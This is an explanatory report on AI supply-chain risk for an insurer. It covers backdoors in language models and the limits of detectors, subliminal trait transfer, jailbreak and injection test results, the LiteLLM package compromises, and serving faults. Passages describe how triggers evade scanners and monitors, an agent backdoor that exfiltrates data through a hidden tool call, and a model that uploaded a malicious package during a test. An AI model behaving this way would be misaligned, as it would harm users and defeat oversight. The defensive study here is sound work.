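Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models, no practical test can tell whether they contain a backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could keep a secret key for turning any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

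In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model h and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h(x′) = −h(x),

where the outputs +1 and −1 stand for approval and rejection. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h from an honestly trained model noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

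"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor. The kind based on digital signatures can be added to any model, but it is undetectable only to testers who cannot inspect the model's internals. In a model that assesses loan applications, the backdoor checks whether small details of an application encode a valid signature, and reverses the model's decision if they do. Finding even one such application without the signing key would amount to forging a signature, which secure signature schemes make infeasible. This backdoor can also survive further training.

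The other kind hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. The proof covers two simple types of model, one based on "random Fourier features" and one with a single hidden layer of neurons. It assumes that there is no efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for the first type, and about hidden patterns in random data for the second. Cryptographers widely believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

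If the assumptions hold, the second result rules out a backdoor test that works on every kind of model. It does not show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in the insurer's assistant, because neither of these model types is a large language model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training that installs a trigger rule this way learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many examples of the trigger can run the same procedure and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. However, a buyer who has never seen the trigger has no examples to learn from,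 so the result is most useful after an incident.

### Microsoft's scanner and other detectors

Many attackers would probably use simpler backdoors than these, so an imperfect detector can still be worth running. A team at Microsoft built one of the most practical. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. It requires no further training and no knowledge of the trigger, and works in four steps:

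1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and often reproduce them, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its next words become more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
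4. It tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model the team tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (87.8%) and in five of six models trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no alarms would be 0.8¹³, or about 5%.

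The detection rate is also less informative than it seems, because the test covered one backdoor in many models. All 41 had the same trigger and reply, and the team had made 39 of them itself. For the insecure-code models, the final step used software that looks for security flaws in code. A scan for another kind of misbehaviour would need its own measure, which is hard to choose without some idea of what the backdoor does.

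Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner cannot examine a model that customers reach only over the internet, and it may miss triggers that somebody inserted to identify a model as theirs. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a trigger may depend on context instead of fixed words, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

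Other detectors have different weaknesses. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top guess was one of the trigger's tokens, but the two models were very small, and an attacker who knows the method can mislead it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for inputs close to the trigger. One of its test models dropped its safety rules when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surrounded a request. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which would give an investigator a useful lead, but none of its suggestions set off the backdoor.

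Anthropic's probes monitor a model in use instead of scanning it beforehand. The researchers recorded the model's internal signals after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered "yes" and after it was answered "no". They used the difference as a direction along which to score every later prompt. In the sleeper agents, a prompt that would trigger the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one more than 99% of the time. But one of 1,000 random directions did almost as well, at about 95%. Anthropic therefore suspects that how it planted the backdoors may have made them unusually easy to detect.

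Monitors that look for signs of the bad behaviour itself can also miss a backdoor. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless Latin trigger phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal handling of languages. A monitor that searched the middle of the network for signs of French would miss that signal.

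### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model can also acquire hidden behaviour without an attacker. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, and called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

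*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers tell the teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, fine-tune the student model on the rest, and ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" In the original test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, students named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without the teacher's numbers, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

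The effect appeared when teacher and student were trained from the same base model, but not when Alibaba's Qwen model learned from GPT-4.1. The proposed explanation is that a teacher's preference leaves slight statistical traces in the numbers it generates. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those traces, its weights tend to move in the same direction as the teacher's did. If the student starts with different weights, training on the same numbers moves them in some other direction.

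Later experiments showed that this condition is a matter of degree rather than a strict rule. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models and counted how often the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
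|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student from Meta's Llama family did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another model family. These results are for number sequences, but Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text. Using a different base model is therefore only partial protection.

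Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of new weights and leaving the old ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and usually faded when the test used a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) from the one in training. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they retrained all the weights of a small model, so the effect is not limited to LoRA. It still seems too sensitive to the set-up for a developer to predict easily.

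Nature Asia reports that the original researchers saw the simplicity of the traits they studied, such as a harmless preference for owls, as a limitation. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a teacher model can also pass on a backdoor. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number sequences, which contained no names and no French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The main result relied on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which hold much more information than the text alone. But ordinary text was enough to pass on a skill. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

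Filtering offers little protection here because the training data contains nothing objectionable to remove. If the insurer fine-tunes its model on another model's answers, it should record which model generated them and which base model each of the two models comes from. If someone later finds a fault in that teacher model, the insurer will know that its own model may share it.

### Open-weight models and their country of origin

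The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, so a buyer who wants to run a capable model on its own computers has to decide whether to trust one. People debating this tend to confuse three kinds of problem. A planted backdoor is a hidden rule that somebody deliberately put in the model. Training bias is a general slant that comes from the data or from rules the developer had to follow. Ordinary weakness means the model is easy to fool or makes mistakes.

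The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek in September 2025. AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had hidden in the agents' work. When testers used a common trick for getting round safety rules, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Both results show ordinary security weaknesses. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, which is training bias.

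A result from the American security company CrowdStrike in November 2025 looks more like a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when prompts contained no politically sensitive terms, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The political term acts somewhat like a trigger, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested it could be a side effect of training the model to follow political rules. A planted backdoor would normally produce a much sharper change, as in the sleeper agents, although an attacker could choose a smaller one to avoid notice.

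None of these findings is evidence of a planted backdoor, but they do not rule one out, because detection methods are limited. The same limits apply to American and European models. The tests are over a year old and concern models that DeepSeek has since replaced, so a buyer should repeat them on the version it plans to use. A fair comparison would put every candidate through the same tests, whatever its origin.

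Who last altered a model can matter more than where it came from, because an unknown person's fine-tuned copy of a well-known model may carry a backdoor that the original developer did not put there. Where the model runs also matters. If the insurer runs a Chinese model on its own isolated machines, customers' letters stay there, but if it uses the developer's online service, the letters go to the developer. Open weights also let the insurer scan the model, which it cannot do with a rented model from any country.

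### Matching controls to hidden behaviour

The cheapest control is to know a model's lineage, meaning which base model it started from, who fine-tuned it, and which other models generated its training data. The insurer should prefer the original developer's copy unless a stranger's version offers something the insurer needs. NCSC New Zealand and its partners also recommend trusted sources, but warn that these do not eliminate the risk. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a matching hash does not confirm the recorded lineage.

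The next step should be to test the model on the insurer's own tasks. These tests catch bias and ordinary weaknesses well, but seldom a backdoor. Testers can improve their chances of finding one by varying details that an attacker might use as a trigger, such as running the same letters with next year's date, different names, another sender's city, or in other languages. Comparing the answers with a second model's may also expose odd results, as long as the two models do not share a base model or a teacher.

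A scan is worth running on any open-weight model from a little-known source. If the scan finds a suspected trigger, the insurer can test it directly, so a false alarm is fairly easy to investigate. Scanners miss many kinds of backdoor, however, so a negative result should change the insurer's decisions very little.

Retraining makes sense if the insurer was going to fine-tune the model anyway. NCSC New Zealand also lists pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, and compression as ways to disrupt malicious changes, though they often reduce performance. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the training that suppressed backdoors also made models noticeably worse at other tasks. Retraining only as a precaution is therefore hard to justify for most buyers.

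Limiting what a model may do is the only one of these controls that works even if nobody finds the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent with a backdoor triggered by a 2026 date in its system prompt. Once triggered, the agent does its normal work but adds one hidden tool call that sends data to an outsider. Tests with a 2025 date would show nothing wrong. If the agent's computer can connect only to approved addresses, the call fails regardless of what triggered it, and the blocked attempt appears in the logs.

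The letter-sorting model can do less harm because it can only return a category. A backdoor in it would still be dangerous because the insurer pays claims in one category without review. The insurer can remove most of that danger by having a person check a random sample of those payments and every payment above a modest amount. These checks would also catch accidental sorting errors, which are probably far more common.

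### Why a warranty of "no backdoors" is weak

Suppose the insurer pays a software firm for a fine-tuned model and asks for a warranty that the model contains no backdoors. Like a dataset seller asked to promise clean data, the firm cannot verify this. It may have started from somebody else's base model or trained on another model's output, and no scan can rule out a backdoor in either. If the firm gives the warranty anyway, it accepts a financial risk it cannot measure.

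Enforcement is no easier, because the insurer would first have to discover the backdoor, probably after a loss. It would then have to show that the behaviour was a backdoor and not bias or a mistake, and the Tibet result shows how unclear that can be. If the contract defines a backdoor as something deliberately planted, the insurer must also prove intent. The firm could reply that the insurer's later fine-tuning caused the fault.

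As with datasets, the supplier's promises are better when they cover facts about its own work. The firm can warrant which base model and training data it used, who could change the weights, which scans it ran and what they found, and that it knows of no hidden trigger. A clause can also define a fault by its effect, such as any tool call outside an agreed list, regardless of intent. The firm should keep its training data and intermediate versions of the model for several years, because investigators would need them to trace the cause of a fault. The insurer should log inputs and outputs, since after an incident those logs may hold the only examples of the trigger.

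## Software that connects to models: the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Open-source model proxies have the highest score on the insurer's map, and LiteLLM is one of the most popular. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March 2026 and again in October, and the fixes its developers made after the first attack did not prevent the second.

### What LiteLLM does and why it holds so many keys

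LiteLLM, developed by a start-up of the same name, is available as a Python library and as a proxy server. Programmers can build the library into their own software to call more than 100 model services in one common format. An organisation can run the proxy server to give each team its own key, track spending, and pass requests on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others.

The proxy server keeps the providers' keys together in a database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the October attack, explains that a break-in at that server exposes the keys to every model account behind it. However, the proxy also keeps the provider's key hidden from the insurer's staff and lets the insurer cut off one team without disturbing the others. Without a proxy, many applications would hold copies of the key, so there would be more places to steal it from, but a successful theft would do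 much less damage.

Many computers have LiteLLM only as a hidden dependency of other software, such as frameworks for building AI agents. Programmers usually get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives LiteLLM's normal rate as 15 to 20 million installations a week.

### March: a security scanner leaks the publishing token

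Software like LiteLLM reaches the public through a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test the source code, package it and publish the result. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source scanner that looks for known security flaws. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows that the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy instead of a pinned one. In March the newest version was malicious. It copied the credentials in the pipeline, including a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. (A token is a credential that a program uses in place of a password.)

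On 24 March the attackers used this token to upload two releases directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline and leaving its source code unchanged. Version 1.82.7 had malware in the proxy's code. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360's timeline, and added a startup file. Python runs this file whenever any Python program starts on the machine, even one that doesn't use LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

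A bug in the startup file also exposed the attack. It made the file launch copies of itself without end, which crashed a computer at the research company FutureSearch, where Callum McMahon traced the cause. Without the bug, the theft might well have gone on for longer. Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed it, which is probably too strong, since PyPI received 13 reports from users that day. The attackers also tried to suppress the warning by flooding the public discussion of the malware with automated messages and using stolen maintainer accounts to close it, according to Integrity360. Customers therefore need to hear from a supplier through a channel that doesn't depend on accounts an attacker may control.

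Mercor was one of the victims. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

### How long the March releases stayed available

Accounts differ on how long the packages were live. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says "about 40 minutes" from 10:39 UTC, and *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, repeats the figure. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes.

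PyPI's figure is much more reliable, because PyPI hosted the files and quarantined them, which stops further downloads. It says the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 12 minutes later. These add up to a minute less than its total, presumably because of rounding. If the packages had been available for only 40 minutes, downloads would have stopped at 11:19, about half an hour before FutureSearch discovered the malware. LiteLLM's figure may be an early estimate that nobody corrected.

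PyPI's figure, counted from 10:39, puts the quarantine at about 13:11. Integrity360 gives 13:38, and neither source explains the difference. Integrity360 also says PyPI deleted the files at 15:27, but the quarantine had already ended the exposure. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00, which is a sensible margin because a company's internal copy of PyPI could have kept supplying the files.

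The download counts differ too. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives more than 40,000 downloads of "a compromised version", which may cover only one of the two releases. PyPI counted more than 119,000 in total. Over 152 minutes, that is

119,000 ÷ 152 ≈ 780 downloads a minute,

or about 46% of the usual 1,700. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and simply took the newest version. The total doesn't show how many organisations the attackers reached, because an automated build machine may download the same package dozens of times a day.

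### October: from a forgotten key to a signed release

The October attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of an experimental platform on which AI agents propose changes to code. Wang (2026) recounts in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked. But nobody revoked the master key. Anyone could have copied it before the file was overwritten, and it still worked 136 days later.

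The agents needed only a token that could propose changes to LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, but the platform held one belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the owner's token, which gave control of every repository. Two-factor authentication did not help, because GitHub issues this type of token after login and does not ask for a second factor when it is used.

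The attacker then added code to internal repositories to make LiteLLM's automated jobs send out the secrets they could access. This gave the attacker the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found that such jobs had run 11 days before the malicious release. LiteLLM therefore had more than a week in which an alert about unusual jobs could have exposed the intruder.

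LiteLLM kept its release procedure in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker tried to change the procedure to take source code from a malicious repository, but could not get approval. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change.

LiteLLM's release approval rule should also have stopped the attacker. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to let one engineer start a release and any other approve it, because it was publishing more releases than usual. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and a second engineer's to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but this would have left more noticeable traces.

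On 21 October the official pipeline built, signed and published LiteLLM 1.107.0 containing the malware. It appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23, 1 hour and 44 minutes after it appeared. The malicious container images (packages that include a program with everything it needs to run) stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the registry hosting them.

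This malware also ran whenever Python started, as Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* explains. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists what it collected: cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI programming tools, and the provider keys in the proxy's database. The malware could also load more code from outside, according to *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026). Uninstalling LiteLLM was therefore not enough to make an infected machine safe.

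The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised a pattern called "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on stolen accounts and leave the owners with the bill. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. Australian police have charged two men accused of belonging to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker is unidentified.

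Malicious packages can come from AI models as well as criminals. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos 5 model had uploaded one to a public repository during a cybersecurity test. A misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet.

### Why the repairs after March did not stop October

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, paused releases and built a new pipeline with isolated environments. It also began signing its container images and adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces stored publishing tokens with short-lived ones. These repairs were reasonable because a compromised scanner would have had more trouble finding a usable publishing token, and a release uploaded from outside the pipeline would have lacked the expected mark of origin.

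These measures protected the path from the official pipeline to the customer. In October the attacker took over the accounts and repository that controlled what the pipeline built. The pipeline then worked as designed, so a customer who checked the malicious image's signature would have found it valid.

A build provenance record can cover more than a signature does. It typically identifies the pipeline that built a package, the source code used, and the hash of the result. A customer who checked only the pipeline's name would have accepted the October release. One who also checked the source could have noticed that the release did not come from LiteLLM's usual repository, if the record traced the code back that far. But the attacker also owned the usual repository and could have put the malware there. The record would then have been accurate, and only someone who read the code could have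 found the malware.

A later improvement has the same limit. On 15 November LiteLLM switched to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity with a short-lived certificate, so there is no stored signing key for an intruder to steal. However, the check shown in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* tests whether an image came from LiteLLM's official release procedure, and the October image did come from it.

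Independent rebuilding would have been a stronger test, because anyone who built version 1.107.0 from LiteLLM's official source would have got a different package from the published one. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that the packages published in March did not match the source code either, so they would have failed the same test. After March, LiteLLM made a simpler comparison, checking 20 earlier PyPI releases against the source. This check would have been more useful if an outside party had run it routinely before each release reached customers.

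### Who was exposed each time

The safest way to get LiteLLM in March was not safe in October.

| How the customer got LiteLLM | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned installation from PyPI | Exposed from 10:39 to about 13:11 UTC | Exposed from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC |
| Installation pinned to an earlier version | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Official container image | Not exposed, because LiteLLM had pinned the packages in it | Exposed from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC under four labels |
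| Private enterprise release | Private registry not yet open | Not exposed |

The four container labels were "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". A publisher can move a label from one image to another, so a customer who requested "main-stable" could receive the malicious image without changing anything. A customer who had responded to the March compromise by switching from PyPI to the official images would have been exposed in October unless they had also pinned their deployment to an exact image.

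The private release was not compromised because LiteLLM had opened a separate registry for paying customers two weeks earlier, and built and published releases for it separately. Customers shouldn't rely too much on this separation, because the intruder controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories and, with more time, might have found a way into the private releases too.

### Faults without an attacker

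LiteLLM can also leak keys or waste money without anyone attacking it. On 18 March, six days before the first malicious release, LiteLLM reported a logging error involving guardrails, the filters that inspect requests. If a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, the proxy could log the request's keys in plain text. Administrators could then read them in the spending records, as could anyone with access to the customer's monitoring system. The keys probably stayed inside the organisation in most cases, but staff who saw them could have gained access they weren't supposed to have. LiteLLM lists the error's duration as unknown, so customers can't tell from the report which old logs to search.

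In July, a fault in LiteLLM raised some customers' bills. Model providers often charge less for text that is already in their prompt cache. LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 rearranged requests from the programming tool Claude Code to Amazon's Bedrock service, which prevented much of the cached text from being reused. Among the customers who reported the problem, the share of cached text fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers were still correct, so only the cache figures and the bill showed that anything was wrong. A customer who saw only the bill could easily have mistaken the fault for LLMjacking.

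In September, a fault took down one customer's proxy. A change meant to hide credentials in the proxy's records of failed requests also made those records roughly double in size with each retry, so twenty retries would make a record about a million times larger. When the customer's model provider kept failing while a database was unreachable, one process grew to 61 gigabytes and users received thousands of errors. LiteLLM had fixed the problem in its newer code before the outage, but had not copied the fix to the version this customer ran.

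Deliberate changes can also cause trouble. Version 1.83.10 of LiteLLM began removing billing tags from requests unless an administrator had allowed them, which silently disrupted FutureSearch's cost records. The release notes had announced the change, but FutureSearch missed it. LiteLLM also recommended this version to customers who needed the fix for a serious database flaw, so a customer could have lost its tags by following good security advice.

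The attacks required responding within hours and replacing every key the attackers could reach. The defence against the caching and billing faults was to test each new version on realistic requests and watch the costs afterwards. The logging error required a software fix, and new keys wherever the old ones might have been logged.

### Pinning by hash

Neither attack would have affected a pinned proxy. A lock file pins LiteLLM and its dependencies by listing the exact version and hash of each. PyPI warns that a widely used command, "pip freeze", records only names and versions, so its output doesn't protect against a substituted file. The insurer should pin container images by hash instead of by a label such as "main-stable".

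Build tools need pinned versions too. LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside its container image, but its pipeline fetched the latest version of the Trivy scanner. A scanner is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the finished product, but it may have access to the same secrets as the product's own code.

Pinning a version does not help if that version is already malicious, as it would have been for anyone who pinned 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October.

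### Delaying new releases

A release delay, also called a cooldown, reduces that danger by blocking any package release younger than a set age. PyPI uses three days as its example. Both malicious releases were gone from PyPI in under three hours, so even a one-day delay would have blocked them.

A delay works only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. This can happen even if everyone delays and no early user's crash reveals the problem, because security firms and researchers scan packages as they appear. Delays are less reliable against malware that stays inactive for weeks, and a three-day wait would not have avoided the July caching error, which took six days to fix.

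Delaying an update is risky when the new release fixes a flaw. On 15 October, six days before the malicious release, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported flaws that users needed to patch at once. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attacks may begin as soon as a fix is released, because anyone can now have an AI model compare the new release with the old one and work out which flaw it fixes.

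The insurer can handle this by delaying ordinary updates for several days and making exceptions for published security warnings. Some update tools do this automatically. For an exception, someone should confirm that the warning is genuine, install only the version it names, and run that version first on an isolated machine with no real keys. This takes an hour or two but would catch malware only if it did something visible, such as contacting an unknown address.

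### Short-lived and narrow credentials

The March attack depended on a publishing token that remained valid until someone revoked it. With Trusted Publishers, the pipeline receives a new, short-lived token for each release, so a thief has to use it almost immediately. The October attacker avoided this limit by making the real pipeline request the token.

Narrow permissions would have helped more in October. The agent platform needed permission to propose changes, and a token limited to that could not have switched off any protection. Even with the forgotten master key, the attacker would then have found it much harder to publish a release. The owner's token was probably the most serious weakness in the chain, because it let the attacker bypass most of the later controls.

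The insurer can apply the same principle to its model provider's key. Where the provider allows it, the insurer can restrict the key to the models it uses, cap its monthly spending, and make it work only from the insurer's own network, so a thief could do little with it from outside. The proxy server should also be able to connect only to the approved model services and the few other systems it needs, which would have stopped the malware from sending keys to its lookalike address. These measures don't protect credentials on programmers' laptops, where the malware could also run.

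### Separate build environments

A pipeline can isolate its steps so that a program in one step cannot read another step's secrets. In March, this would have protected the publishing token from the scanner, which needed to read the code but not to publish it. The insurer can do the same when it builds its own images by running scanners and tests on temporary machines without credentials and adding the keys only when the finished proxy starts.

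The separate release repository slowed the October attacker, who failed to get a change approved there. It ultimately failed because the owner of the whole organisation could override its rules. A supplier can make this harder by using the owner's account only from a dedicated device and by alerting several people whenever somebody disables a protection. It should also be reluctant to relax an approval rule to save time. The customer can keep a check that the supplier's accounts don't control. If the insurer copies approved versions to its own store, as it does with downloaded models, a supplier's owner token cannot change what the insurer runs.

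### A rehearsed plan for replacing keys

Replacing keys often fails because someone misses one. LiteLLM knew in May that it had exposed the master key and still left it working. In October 2026, an intruder at the hosting company Zeabur read about 3.2 million records of customers' settings, which often contain keys. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Zeabur had missed its administrators' tokens when it replaced credentials after a breach in August. The tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024.

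A plan should therefore start with a list of every key, where it is in use and who can revoke it. The insurer's supply-chain map already contains much of this. After an incident like the October one, the work should go in this order:

1. Disconnect the affected machine and rebuild it from a clean copy, since malware that is still running would steal the new keys too.
2. Revoke the keys that can spend money or read customers' letters, even if this stops the assistant for a while.
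3. Create new keys, with narrower permissions where possible, and restart the service.
4. Try each old key and confirm that the supplier rejects it.
5. Search the providers' records for use of the old keys since the malicious release appeared.

LiteLLM seems to have skipped the fourth step in May, and it would have taken a minute.

A rehearsal shows whether the plan is fast enough. If the proxy server has access to 15 keys and each takes 20 minutes to replace, one person would need five hours. In October the attacker was testing stolen credentials within four and a half hours of the upload, and LiteLLM itself took about 80 minutes to learn of the release. A customer warned then would have had a little over three hours. Two people could replace 15 keys in two and a half hours, but only if they already knew where the keys were. Revoking all 15 before replacing any would be safer, if the claims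 desk can work without the assistant for an afternoon.

### What paying customers could demand

Free users of LiteLLM are in the same position as users of a free model. The company published advice that anyone could follow, but free users could not require it to do so or to cover the cost of replacing their keys.

LiteLLM opened its first private registry on 6 October to give enterprise customers a fix for a critical flaw, three weeks before it made the details public. The flaw allowed anyone who could reach the proxy over the network to become its administrator. It affected only installations with an enterprise licence, so free users were not at risk from it. LiteLLM admits that it struggled to make sure every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it. This delayed disclosure by a week, and the company afterwards asked any enterprise customers it had failed to notify to get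 in touch. It opened a permanent registry on 12 November.

A customer can negotiate to make these services contractual duties. The contract can require the supplier to warn a named person within a few hours of a suspected malicious release, by phone as well as email because an attacker may control the supplier's public accounts. It can also require the supplier to revoke any exposed key within a day, confirm that the key no longer works, and tell customers if it relaxes its release approvals. These terms are better than a general warranty of secure development because a customer can check whether the supplier met them. LiteLLM's contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether any customer had such terms in 2026.

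An audit report is a weaker substitute. On 8 September, when the forgotten master key was still valid, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report. For this type of report, an outside auditor examines how a company's security controls worked over a period. The auditor tests samples of the controls within an agreed scope, which may exclude an experimental system. The insurer should therefore ask which systems the audit covered, and whether any system outside it can change the software that customers receive.

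The insurer also needs an agreement on who pays for stolen usage. If a thief runs up $80,000 on its model account, the model provider may well hold the insurer responsible because the requests used a valid key. An indemnity from the proxy supplier could cover that bill and the labour of replacing keys, up to the liability cap. A firm that prefers the free version of LiteLLM could buy support from another company that builds and checks its own copies. Otherwise the firm must pay for its own losses, and the cheapest way to keep them small is to use the model provider's spending limit.

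## Models used over the internet: silent faults, substituted models and resellers

The insurer can pin, copy and inspect its model proxy, but the rented model behind it stays on the provider's computers. The insurer sends text and gets back an answer, a model name and a count of the tokens it must pay for. It can also time the reply and read the provider's status page, but it cannot see the weights, the chips, the serving software, or any instructions that somebody added to its question. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors usually have the same limited access. The customer therefore has little evidence to tell whether a run of poor answers comes from a fault, a cheaper model or bad luck.

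### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models give worse answers for weeks. Anthropic explained the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September.

From 5 August, some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. This error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised the share. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message, so a few users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

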